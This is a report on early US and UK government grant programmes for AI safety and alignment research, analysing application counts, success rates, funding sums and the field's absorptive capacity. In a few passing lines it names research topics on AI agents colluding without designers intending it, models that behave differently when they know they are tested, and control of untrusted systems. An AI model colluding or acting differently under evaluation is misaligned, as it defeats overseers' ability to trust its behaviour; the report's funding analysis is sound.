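# Early government grant programmes for AI alignment and safety: applications, awards and spending

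## What are these programmes, and what does absorptive capacity mean?

Since 2023, a few governments have offered grants for research on making artificial intelligence safe. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university science, opened one of the earliest calls for applications in February 2023. The UK followed with three funds run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when it launched all three funds.

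These funds are small, ranging from a few million to a few tens of millions. A finance ministry thinking of adding to them would want to know whether offering ten times as much for alignment research would lead to good work, or whether the money would go to weaker projects or sit unspent. Ministers have already had to make a similar decision. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without specifying how much would go to grants.

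### Alignment research and systemic AI safety

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system that pursues a goal close to, but different from, the intended one. The Alignment Project is the largest fund run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out two priority questions, either of which applicants could work on. The first is how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. The second is how to stop a system from carrying out such actions even when it attempts them.

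Systemic AI safety focuses on the institutions and infrastructure into which people deploy AI, rather than on the model itself. The AI Safety Institute argued in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* that the risks to people depend on these surroundings as well as on the models. Fake images are the standard example. A researcher could try to change the model that generates them or intervene on the platforms that spread them. The UK government included the second approach in the scope of its grants in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*.

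The distinction matters for the finance ministry because only some of these calls were for alignment research. The UK's first fund was for systemic safety. Its second, the Challenge Fund, covered both alignment and other safety work. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas, which are alignment, safeguards against misuse, methods for controlling AI systems, and the resilience of infrastructure. NSF's call was for learning systems with rigorous evidence of safety, in fields such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) counts "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, which is an alignment problem, but much of the work it invited, such as robustness to rare events, is broader than alignment. A large number of applications to one of these calls is therefore only indirect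 evidence about the supply of alignment research.

### How a grant call works

The Alignment Project makes a good model, since AISI published guidance on every stage.

A call begins with a text that sets out the scope, who may apply, how large a grant can be and how the funder will judge proposals. The *announced* sum comes from this text or its press release.

Applicants then send an expression of interest, a short first-stage application that the funder uses to decide who may submit a full one. For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute asked for up to five past research outputs and three main written answers, on the problem (500 words), the deliverables and timeline (500 words) and the budget (200 words). When a funder reports how many people applied to a two-stage call, it is usually counting expressions of interest.

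AISI's staff then draw up a shortlist. They check eligibility, carry out initial due diligence and assess the remaining proposals on five criteria: whether each is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. The published timetable allowed one week for this, from 10 to 17 September 2025. Shortlisting for the systemic safety grants differed in that outside reviewers assessed every application. The AI Safety Institute warned in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), its answers to applicants' questions, that it might use partial randomisation at this stage, choosing some of the shortlist by lot.

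Shortlisted applicants write a full proposal with a detailed budget. In the Alignment Project, they had four weeks to do this, and each worked with a research sponsor, an AISI researcher who helps improve the proposal and follows the project afterwards. This stage gives a second, smaller count of applications and a firmer figure for the money requested.

A panel then scores the full proposals. AISI kept its panel independent of the research sponsors because a sponsor has helped to write the proposal being judged. Each outside funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria. This stage determines the number of projects selected, which is usually the number given in the press release. The counts shrink from stage to stage. For the systemic safety grants, the AI Security Institute reported over 300 applications, 82 shortlisted proposals and 20 grants in *Strengthening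 AI resilience*.

Selection is only an intention to fund. The selected applicant receives a funding agreement, has two weeks to sign it, and should start within two weeks of signing. The *awarded* sum is the total value of the signed agreements.

AISI pays monthly in arrears, only after the work or spending has happened and the grantee has reported on milestones. It may pay in advance in exceptional cases. The *paid* sum is therefore low for most of a project's life, even when the project is going well. At the end, the grantee submits a final report, which AISI's team checks against the agreed outcomes. Any official judgement of whether the money bought good work would have to start from these reports.

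NSF's call required neither a letter of intent nor a preliminary proposal, so every applicant sent a full proposal, with a project description of up to 15 pages. An application to NSF and an expression of interest to AISI took very different amounts of effort to prepare, and any comparison of the two counts should allow for that.

### Success rates and sums, with an invented example

Suppose a ministry announces £10 million for a two-stage call. It receives 200 expressions of interest, which together ask for £60 million. It shortlists 50 applicants, whose full proposals ask for £18 million. The panel judges 35 of these good enough to fund. The ministry has kept back £1 million for running costs, and it signs agreements with 25 applicants worth £9 million. A year later those 25 have received £3 million. (All of these numbers are made up.)

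The *success rate* is awards divided by applications. Here it is 12.5% (25 out of 200) or 50% (25 out of 50), depending on the stage at which applications are counted, so a success rate is nearly useless unless that stage is stated.

*Oversubscription* is demand above what a call can fund, and it too can be measured in two ways, by number of applications or by money. The ministry received eight applications for every award, and applicants asked for six times the announced sum. The figures differ because the winners asked for more than the average applicant (£360,000 against £300,000) and because £1 million of the announced sum never went to grants. By the full-proposal stage, requests had fallen to 1.8 times the announced sum. Early requests are rough in real calls as well. For its systemic safety grants, the AI Safety Institute at first wanted only an approximate budget of up to £200,000,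 and it asked for details only from applicants who reached the panel.

The ministry announced £10 million, awarded £9 million and paid £3 million. A newspaper could report any of these figures as government spending on AI safety.

The announced sum is the hardest of them to pin down. The government advertised up to £8.5 million for systemic safety in May 2024, but Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* describes an initial £4 million that would grow to £8.5 million as the scheme progressed. The Alignment Project, by contrast, launched with over £15 million and awarded over £27 million in its first round, after more backers had joined, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Some support also comes in kind. The funding described at the launch in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard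 AI development* included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, which researchers can spend on experiments but not on salaries.

### Absorptive capacity

The term has two separate histories, and they are easy to confuse.

In management research, the term comes from *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), where it means a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. Cohen and Levinthal argue mainly that this ability depends on what the firm already knows. They drew on studies of individual learning, including one in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. A firm that fails to invest early in an area may therefore be unable to catch up later, because it lacks the background to understand what others have found.

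Aid economists had by then been using the phrase for decades in a different sense, to mean how much money a poor country can use well. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney (2007), in *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity*, trace the concern to a World Bank annual report of 1949 and find four meanings in the aid literature. Some writers mean a long lag between promising money and paying it. Others mean side effects on the whole economy, such as a rising currency that hurts exporters. A third meaning is the weakening of institutions that come to depend on donors. The fourth, classical meaning is falling returns, where past some point each further million achieves less than the one before.

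From here on, this report uses the classical meaning of absorptive capacity because it answers the finance ministry's question. Absorptive capacity is the amount of money a field can use in a given period while the last project funded still meets a stated quality bar. To measure it, one would rank every available project from best to worst, go down the list until a project falls below the bar, and add up the cost of the projects above that point. A lower bar gives a larger capacity, so a capacity figure can't be interpreted without knowing the bar.

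In the invented example, the panel found 35 proposals above its bar. At £360,000 each they would cost £12.6 million, so the ministry could have awarded £3.6 million more than it did without lowering its standard. With ten times its budget, £100 million, it could have funded all 200 applicants, including those below the bar, and still had £40 million left. A ministry can therefore reject seven in eight applicants and still be far from able to use ten times the money.

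That £12.6 million is a minimum estimate, and possibly much too low. It excludes good ideas from the 150 applicants who never reached the panel, as well as everyone who did not apply because the call was small, short or unknown to them. Most of the disagreement about absorptive capacity in this field is about how much to add for these people.

Slow payment is a poor guide to any of this. *Aid absorption* (Haider, 2018), a review written for the UK's aid ministry, describes the most basic measure in use, which divides the money a recipient has spent in a year by the money donors offered. For the invented call that gives 30%, which is low because the call's ministry pays in arrears and the projects are in their first year, not because the field is struggling to use its grants.

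Two further lessons from the aid literature seem to carry over. The first is that the speed of an increase can matter. Haider reports a study of public investment which found that projects started during a rapid increase in spending were less likely to succeed, although the effect was fairly small. Roads and power stations are very different from alignment research, so this is only a reason to ask about the pace of an increase. The second is that capacity can grow. In the 1950s economists treated low absorptive capacity as a problem for aid to solve, and it only later became a standard warning against giving more. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney argue that aid itself, and the form it takes, strongly influences how much a country can absorb. If the same is true of research, a field that couldn't absorb ten times as much money next year might be able to in six years, since a grant that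 trains a doctoral student today adds to the supply of applicants later.

*Additionality* is the share of funded work that would not have happened without the grant. A field might absorb a great deal of money with little additionality if existing projects only change funders. On its *Grants* page, the AI Security Institute asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that would not otherwise occur, but applicants' claims about this are hard to check.

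### What can limit it

The most obvious limit is people, because each project needs someone able to lead it and such people have finite time. Funders' rules reflect this. NSF allowed an investigator to take part in one proposal per deadline and to hold a leading or senior role on at most two awards over the life of the programme. Ideas are a separate constraint, because a field can have plenty of capable researchers but few problems that they know how to attack. Absorptive capacity in Cohen and Levinthal's sense matters here, since a mathematician new to alignment needs some background to tell a promising question from a dead end. Compute, the processing power needed to train and test AI models, can hold up experimental work even where people and ideas are available.

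Host institutions get less attention. Individuals without an eligible employer could not apply for the systemic safety grants, and the AI Safety Institute told applicants to leave their host organisation time for its own checks before the deadline. Payment in arrears also means the host has to cover salaries until the money arrives. A large university can do that easily, but a new non-profit with three staff may not be able to.

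The remaining limits are on the funder's side. Haider makes the same point about aid, where donors who misjudge local conditions or impose too many procedures reduce what a recipient can absorb. The systemic safety grants needed more than 150 outside reviewers, and in a small field the people best able to review are often applicants themselves. Programme staff then have to run checks, negotiate agreements and read milestone reports. A call that gives every shortlisted applicant a research sponsor also needs more AISI researchers as the shortlist grows. If the funder's capacity is the main limit, a larger grant budget will do little until the funder hires more people, even if many good researchers are waiting for funding.

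### The main programmes

The dates below show when each funder announced or opened its programme, and the sums are the figures it stated at the time. For the Challenge Fund, AISI's grants page lists a funding range per project but no total.

| Programme | Funder | Launch date | Announced sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 27 February 2023 | $20 million over two years |
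| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AISI, with UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency | 22 May 2024 | Up to £8.5 million |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | 5 March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 per project |
| Alignment Project | AISI, with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders | 30 July 2025 | Over £15 million |

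## What did the UK's first safety grants draw, and whom did they fund?

AISI ran two grant calls before the Alignment Project: the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund. It published the number of applications, the size of the shortlist and the name of every winner for the Systemic AI Safety Grants, but little more than a rough application count for the Challenge Fund.

### The rules of the Systemic AI Safety Grants

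Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, announced the programme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. The UK government named Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher joining AISI on secondment, and Christopher Summerfield, one of AISI's research directors, to lead it within the institute. Labour won the general election in July, and Computer Weekly reported that the new ministers gave the details and opened the call for applications on 15 October, nearly five months after the announcement.

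According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, ministers allotted the initial £4 million of the £8.5 million to a first phase of around 20 projects. Each grant was worth up to £200,000 and ran for 12 months. Applicants had six weeks to apply, until 26 November.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) used the first phase largely to survey the field. It wanted to collect ideas about which problems AI would cause for institutions and infrastructure, and to build a community of researchers working on them. It also hoped to fund groups it knew little about or had underestimated. It judged the phase mainly by whether the projects pointed to good directions for larger grants and whether the grantees came to share an understanding of the subject. Small grants spread over many topics suit that purpose, though they are a less natural way to spend a large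 sum.

The UK AI Security Institute invited work on AI-generated misinformation, critical infrastructure, changes in the labour market and the infrastructure that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would need. It asked applicants to think about the next two to five years and to assume that AI models would become more capable, personalised and connected to one another.

The project lead had to work for a UK organisation. This could be a university or another body registered with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), or a business or other non-academic organisation that could lawfully receive government subsidies. Up to 30% of a grant could go to international partners. Researchers abroad could join as co-leads, but they could not take over the project if the UK lead dropped out.

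Each person could lead only one application, though they could also co-lead one other. If applicants followed this rule, the more than 300 applications had as many different leads. AISI set no limit on applications from a single host organisation.

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) set a tight timetable. According to its *Systemic Safety Grants*, applicants would hear the result of the first review by mid-December, which gave reviewers less than three weeks. Shortlisted applicants then had until 9 January to send a detailed budget. AISI planned to decide by mid-January and wanted every project ready to start on 5 February. It allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances, and the host had to pay for any overrun.

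These terms probably favoured existing teams. A university would struggle to recruit a researcher in the three weeks between the decision and the start date, and a good candidate may not want a one-year job, so most leads would have had to rely on existing staff. The call was therefore a fair test of how many working researchers would turn to this subject for £200,000, but a poor one of how many new people a longer grant could bring in.

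### From 300 applications to 20 grants

Universities, businesses and non-profits in the UK and abroad applied to the AI Security Institute (AISI). Two parts of UKRI ran the assessment: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. Outside reviewers drew up a shortlist. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, judged the shortlisted applications on merit and potential impact, and AISI made the final choice.

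AISI published the counts below but no success rates, so the percentages are calculated from those counts. Two are upper limits because AISI gave the number of applications only as "over 300".

| Stage | Applications considered | Applications selected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Over 300 | 82 | At most 27% |
| Panel and AISI's final choice | 82 | 20 | 24% |
| Whole call | Over 300 | 20 | At most 6.7% |

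AISI did not publish how much money the applicants asked for. With grants limited to £200,000 each, 300 applicants could have requested at most £60 million in total (slightly more, since there were over 300), and 20 winners could have received at most £4 million.

Having 300 applicants for 20 grants is evidence of heavy demand, but it doesn't show that applicants wanted 15 times the money on offer. That figure comes from multiplying both numbers by the £200,000 ceiling, so it is just the ratio of applicants to winners. If the typical applicant had asked for £120,000, the requests would have totalled £36 million, or nine times the £4 million budget.

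The 24% success rate at the final stage is an even weaker measure of quality, because the AI Safety Institute had settled on the number of awards before anyone applied. In its May 2024 guidance, it expected to offer around 20 grants, and the first-phase budget of £4 million would pay for exactly 20 at the full £200,000. With the number of awards set, the success rate depended only on the length of the shortlist. The same 20 projects could have won from a shortlist of 60, for a rate of 33%, or from a shortlist of 160, for a rate of 12.5%.

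AISI expected to fund "around 20" proposals but hadn't promised to, so it could have stopped at 12 if the panel had liked only 12. That it funded 20 is therefore weak evidence that at least 20 of the 82 proposals met whatever minimum standard it had in mind. The number of awards doesn't show whether any of the other 62 also met that standard, because AISI would still have funded about 20 if the panel had thought 50 were excellent.

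The shortlist of 82 is hard to interpret too. The reviewers may have stopped finding good proposals at that point, or 82 may be roughly as many as one panel could read in early January. AISI had also kept the option of choosing part of the shortlist by lot, and it did not say in its results whether it had done so. If it had, some rejected applicants were about as good as some shortlisted ones.

AISI chose projects based on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives", so it could pass over a strong proposal that was too similar to another. The panel's scores would resolve most of this uncertainty by showing how quickly quality fell after the twentieth project, but AISI has not released them.

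### Who won, and for what

Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects, if the first organisation that AISI lists for each project is the lead. Oxford has three, Edinburgh and King's College London have two each, and ten others have one each. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI; the science and research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety; and Newton's Tree, a company that works on AI in healthcare. In May 2024 the government named the Turing Institute as a partner in delivering the programme, but by October it named only the two UKRI bodies.

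Businesses won little, although the call was open to them. Newton's Tree leads one project, and two marine and robotics firms, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics, are partners in one of the King's College London projects. AISI did not break down the applicants by type, so it is unclear whether few businesses applied or many applied and were rejected. Few projects have overseas partners. One of the Oxford projects includes McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and a project led by Southampton includes Queensland University of Technology in Australia.

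AISI described the portfolio under seven subjects but did not say which projects belonged to each, so the counts here come from matching project titles to those descriptions. Two of the seven projects in the first row, from Nottingham and East Anglia, could reasonably be counted under other subjects.

| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sectors, such as healthcare, finance and law | 7 | AI agents in judicial decision-making (Ulster) |
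| Workers and workplaces | 3 | Safety of AI in the public sector (Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin) |
| Security of AI infrastructure | 3 | Running AI models confidentially (Imperial College London) |
| Misinformation | 2 | AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents (Alan Turing Institute) |
| Privacy | 2 | AI in wearable devices (Glasgow and Edinburgh) |
| Interaction between AI agents | 2 | Cooperation among groups of agents (King's College London) |
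| How AI systems make decisions | 1 | Hard choices (Oxford) |

In one project, Carl Macrae at Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them, as aviation has done with accidents for decades. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London is working on how people in workplaces can counter the risks of AI, and AISI's summary of the portfolio includes risk training for union workers. The Southampton project, with University College London and the Australian partner, studies models that can work out where a photograph was taken. Its researchers plan to measure the risk to people's privacy and look for ways to reduce it.

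None of these is alignment research. They would be worth doing even if every AI system did exactly what its developers intended, because a stalker could still use one to find out where a photograph was taken.

The clearest exception is *AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model*, led by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford. Chang is a philosopher best known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal, because a small improvement to one would not settle the choice. Most formal models of decision-making rank any two options as better, worse or equal, so a system built on them will treat a hard choice as an easy one or as a coin toss. AISI describes this part of the portfolio as improving AI decision theory so that systems make safer and more aligned choices, which puts the project within alignment even in the narrow sense.

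Three other projects come close to being alignment research. Two, at Edinburgh and King's College London, study how AI agents behave in games and whether they might start to compete or collude without any designer intending it. The third, at Oxford, concerns the safety of agents that operate a computer, and includes methods for evaluating and certifying them. Of the 20 projects, one counts as alignment under a strict definition and four under a generous one.

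AISI had asked for this kind of work, and many people were equipped to do it. A specialist in accidents, a sociologist of work or a telecoms engineer could apply using what they already knew, with AI as a new case. British universities have a very large number of such people and far fewer who already know enough to work on alignment. A call for alignment research with the same budget and deadline might well have drawn far fewer applications.

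### The Challenge Fund

AISI's next call was closer to alignment, which was among its priorities along with human control of AI systems. It opened on 5 March 2025, three weeks after the institute changed its name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes a £5 million programme. With grants of £50,000 to £200,000, that would fund 25 to 100 projects.

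Unlike under the systemic grants, researchers anywhere in the world could lead a project without a British partner. They had to belong to an academic institution or a non-profit, however, so a company such as Newton's Tree could not have applied. Applicants could also submit an expression of interest at any time while the fund was open. The AI Security Institute aimed to sift each one within two to four weeks, gave shortlisted applicants about two weeks to write a full proposal with the help of a research sponsor, and promised a decision within four weeks after that. The whole process would take eight to ten weeks. The government said it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, by 28 May.

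The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) posted *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* at about the time those 12 weeks ran out. The update reported "over a hundred" applications in the first three months, which is the only official count for the fund. The figure almost certainly refers to expressions of interest, and it may include some people twice, since AISI invited unsuccessful applicants to try again. The update did not name any winners.

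AISI had originally planned to pay grantees only after they finished their projects, so a host would have had to cover the whole cost, up to £200,000, until then. After hearing from potential applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears, which it said would help smaller organisations in particular. It also published guidance on costs, because budgets had confused many people, and revised its list of research priorities.

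The first hundred or so applications came in under terms that would have put off many of the small non-profits the fund was meant to reach, though how many stayed away is unknown. A funder's own terms can reduce demand for its grants in this way, and a ministry that looked only at the number of applications might have blamed the field instead.

Demand for the Challenge Fund looks weaker than it was for the systemic grants. AISI received over 300 applications in six weeks for £4 million of systemic grants, and over 100 in three months for the Challenge Fund's £5 million, which was open to applicants worldwide. Because the Challenge Fund set both a minimum and a maximum grant, a hundred applicants must have requested between £5 million and £20 million in total, or one to four times the budget.

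There are a few reasons not to infer much from this. People tend to apply just before a deadline, and in June the Challenge Fund had no deadline approaching. The payment terms were bad, and businesses could not apply. The topics were also more technical, and fewer people can write a credible proposal on how to control an AI system than on the use of AI in their own profession. Only the last reason bears on absorptive capacity, and its effect can't be separated from the others using the published record.

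The fund closed on 1 August 2025. DSIT listed it twice on Contracts Finder, the government's website for public contracts, and both the 5 March notice (Contracts Finder, 2025) and the 3 July notice give that date. Neither notice lists a winner. Both mark the fund as suitable for small businesses and unsuitable for voluntary organisations, which is nearly the reverse of AISI's own rules.

AISI may have closed the fund early. DSIT last edited both notices on 27 October 2025, so the August deadline may not be the original one. A tender-tracking site's copy of the listing, *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, showed the fund as five months old and open for another seven. If the site copied the March notice, the first deadline was in about March 2026. The official notices also give 1 April 2026 as the start of the contract, which fits a March deadline better than an August one. This evidence is thin,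 and AISI has given no reason for the date. It had opened the much larger Alignment Project two days before, on 30 July, and may have wanted applicants and its own staff to move to that programme. It may equally have had enough good proposals to spend the £5 million.

AISI has never released the Challenge Fund's final application count, number of awards or list of winners, so its success rate cannot be calculated. The closest later figure comes from *Our 2025 year in review*, in which AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote that its programmes for outside researchers had attracted thousands of proposals, but gave no separate number for this fund. The Challenge Fund was the one early British call that explicitly included alignment, and its public record consists of a budget, a closing date and a count of "over a hundred" people who had shown an interest by the summer.

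## How did the Alignment Project choose 60 projects from more than 800 applications?

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025. It was the first of the three UK funds to ask only for alignment research, and its largest grants were five times the size of the Challenge Fund's largest. AISI published the number of proposals at each stage, so outsiders can follow this selection in much more detail than the previous one.

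### The offer and its backers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started with £15 million and offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, enough for 15 projects at the maximum or 300 at the minimum. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI told applicants that the coalition might award more than £1 million, and that a large request would not hurt an application if the budget justified it. It recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general.

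Researchers could also ask for cloud computing credits, or for dedicated hardware if their work raised security concerns. Universities and non-profits would typically get grants, while companies might instead get venture capital, in which a private investor buys a share of the business. Under British subsidy law, a company might be ineligible for a grant if it had already received more than £315,000 in small public subsidies over three financial years. The Challenge Fund, by contrast, had excluded companies altogether. When AISI announced the winners, it did not say how many had taken investment rather than a grant.

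The UK government named ten founding members of the coalition, including AISI. Six more had joined by 20 February 2026, the date of the awards, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

| Type of backer | Founding members, July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency | The AI Safety Institute of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
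| AI and cloud companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Charities, philanthropic funders and investors | The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund | The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

The pool grew to £27 million over the same months. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money.

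In Canada's case, at least, the coalition worked more as a shared application process, from which a funder could pick projects in its own country, than as a pooled fund. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes a federal promise of C$1 million, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute would pay through CIFAR. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, lists four projects at Canadian institutions, each with C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year and a possible second year. All four would cost C$660,000 for one year and C$1.32 million for two, so the pledge would cover the first year of every project but the second year of only two.

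The fund was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares it with Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work. By the newsletter's analysis, Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the newsletter disclosed.) £15 million was worth about $20 million at the time. If it included the £5 million of Amazon credits, the cash came to about $13 million, roughly what Open Philanthropy had given such projects in a year.

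### Who could apply

AISI opened the fund to researchers of any nationality, in any country, subject to checks on their organisation. It set no limit on applications from one institution, and one person could submit several if the proposals were distinct, though anyone who won more than once would have to show they could run the projects at the same time. These rules were looser than those of the systemic safety grants. AISI also encouraged people it had turned down for the two earlier funds to apply again, so some of the applications may have been reworked versions of rejected proposals.

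The Alignment Project deliberately sought applicants from outside the field. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment. The institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the research agenda into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It advises readers to go straight to their own subject, so an economist could start from a problem in economics without first reading the whole alignment literature. Applicants could also propose work that was not on the list, including non-technical work.

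The choice of topics was also a sensible way to look for new researchers. AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, an introduction to the agenda on the forum LessWrong, that it had concentrated on areas the AI safety community underrates. A funder that follows that community's tastes will mostly hear from its existing members and learn little about who else might do the work. The risk is that the community had good reasons for neglecting some of the areas AISI chose.

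Some rules limited this openness. The project lead needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, which excluded most doctoral students. If a shortlisted proposal named a student as lead, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to ask the team to name someone else rather than reject the proposal. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI said it might pair them with an organisation to manage the money. But it warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of having delivered research, and it refused to pay for training because it said teams should already have the skills they needed.

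These terms suited established researchers from other fields much better than people who wanted to retrain. A professor of economics with no record in alignment could offer her published work as evidence. A software engineer who wanted to retrain had no such record and could not use the grant to build one. The call therefore tested how many working researchers would move some of their time into alignment. It provides little evidence of how many new researchers might emerge from a longer grant that allowed more time for results.

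### How AISI sifted the applications

AISI's research sponsors, researchers who would later help shortlisted teams, judged the eligible first-stage forms. A proposal had to pass all five of AISI's criteria, so an excellent idea would fail if the team could not carry it out. When asked which criteria mattered most, AISI said it would look at each form as a whole.

At the 1,200-word limit, 800 forms would come to 960,000 words, and applicants could also list up to 4,000 past research outputs in total. AISI had planned to finish reading in about a week. With so little time per form, the sponsors may well have missed some good proposals, but nobody outside AISI can tell how many because it has not published its scores.

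Such errors probably affected newcomers more than established alignment researchers. Someone who has worked on alignment for years knows which problems AISI cares about and can make the case in 500 words. A newcomer with an equally good idea may describe it in unfamiliar terms or leave out the step that links it to alignment. A sponsor could have fixed this quickly, but only shortlisted applicants got one. AISI gave no individual feedback to applicants it rejected at this stage. Those applicants could revise their proposals for a later round, but AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

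Shortlisted teams then worked with their sponsor for three or four weeks to settle the project's scope, work through its methods and risks, and match the budget to the research. Before each team submitted its application, the sponsor made a final check that it met the programme's standards. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then made the final assessment without the sponsor.

Letting each funder score by its own criteria suits a coalition with such different members, because CIFAR can look for Canadian projects and an investor can look for a business that might make money. It may also have given AI companies a say in which outsiders would study the safety of systems like theirs. When the UK government announced the new members, OpenAI's Mia Glaese argued for company funding on the grounds that no one organisation can solve the hardest problems and that independent teams need to test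 different assumptions. Her argument depends on the teams being independent, but AISI has not said which funders scored proposals or whether any of them blocked one. OpenAI and Microsoft may have joined too late to affect the choice, since AISI had planned to decide by November 2025.

### The success rate at each stage

The counts come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The percentages are calculated from these counts, and two are upper limits because AISI gave the number of applications only as "800+".

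| Stage | Applications considered | Applications selected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage forms | Over 800 | 101 | At most 12.6% |
| Full proposals | 101 | 60 | 59% |
| Whole call | Over 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% |

The rate in the middle row is exact only if all 101 shortlisted teams submitted a full proposal. If a few dropped out, the true rate was slightly higher.

Applicants to the Alignment Project had about the same overall chance of funding as applicants to the systemic safety grants, where the success rate was at most 6.7%. The Alignment Project rejected a larger share at the first stage, about seven in eight based on a short form, and then funded three in five of the rest. The systemic call rejected roughly three-quarters of applicants at each of its two stages.

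The success rate at the second stage, 59%, was high partly because of how AISI ran the process. AISI said it would shortlist proposals according to their likelihood of winning funding, and then lent each team an expert to improve its chances. The growth of the funding pool, which nearly doubled between the launch and the announcement, must have helped too. So the high rate does not mean that the standard was low.

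The 60 awards are better evidence of quality than the 20 systemic grants, because AISI had more or less settled the number of systemic grants in advance. It had no target for awards and no quota for the shortlist in the Alignment Project, so the number funded depended more on the proposals and their cost. If AISI kept to its rule, people who had not helped to write the proposals judged that each of the 60 met all five criteria. AISI has not said how many of the other 41 also met them.

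The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, an average of 1.7 per institution, so interest was spread well beyond a handful of large laboratories. The winners are in eight countries. AISI did not publish a breakdown of applications by country, but the drop from 42 countries to eight would be unremarkable if most applications came from a few countries with many AI researchers.

### What the winners work on

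The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a list of all 60 awardees and said their fields included mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. It has since put the total at "over 60". The Alignment Project's remit also includes control, which covers ways of using an AI system safely when its developers cannot be sure they can trust it.

The counts below cover only the ten projects that AISI or the winners' own institutions described in their announcements. AISI chose three of them to show the range of the portfolio. Four come from CIFAR's announcement, two from *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from Stanford's management science and engineering department, and one from the ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. The sample is poor for estimating shares by country because it contains every Canadian project that CIFAR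 paid for and no British projects.

| Project | Leads | Institution | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | LawZero, Canada | Machine learning |
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Yale and MIT, US | Economics |
| More predictable training | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Stanford, US | Physics |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Benjamin Van Roy | Stanford, US | Management science |
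| Data on human preferences | John Duchi | Stanford, US | Statistics |
| Guarantees for groups of AI agents | Zhijing Jin | Toronto, Canada | Computer science |
| Simulated physics data | Yonatan Kahn | Toronto, Canada | Physics |
| Corrective training after deployment | Linglong Kong | Alberta, Canada | Statistics |
| Risks of rare failures | Bei Jiang | Alberta, Canada | Statistics |
| Models that know they are being tested | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute, Germany | Machine learning |

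Universities lead eight of the ten projects, a non-profit leads one and a research institute leads one. Three of the projects are in statistics, two in physics, two in machine learning, and one each in economics, computer science and management science. So only three of the ten leads or teams come from computer science or machine learning, where one would expect most alignment researchers to work.

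Eight of the projects are fairly directly about alignment. The other two, from Kahn and from Silverstein and Ganguli, are basic research on how AI systems learn, which may later be useful for alignment. Of the 20 systemic safety grants, one was for an alignment project, or four on a generous count, so the change of remit led to a larger share of alignment projects, as one would hope.

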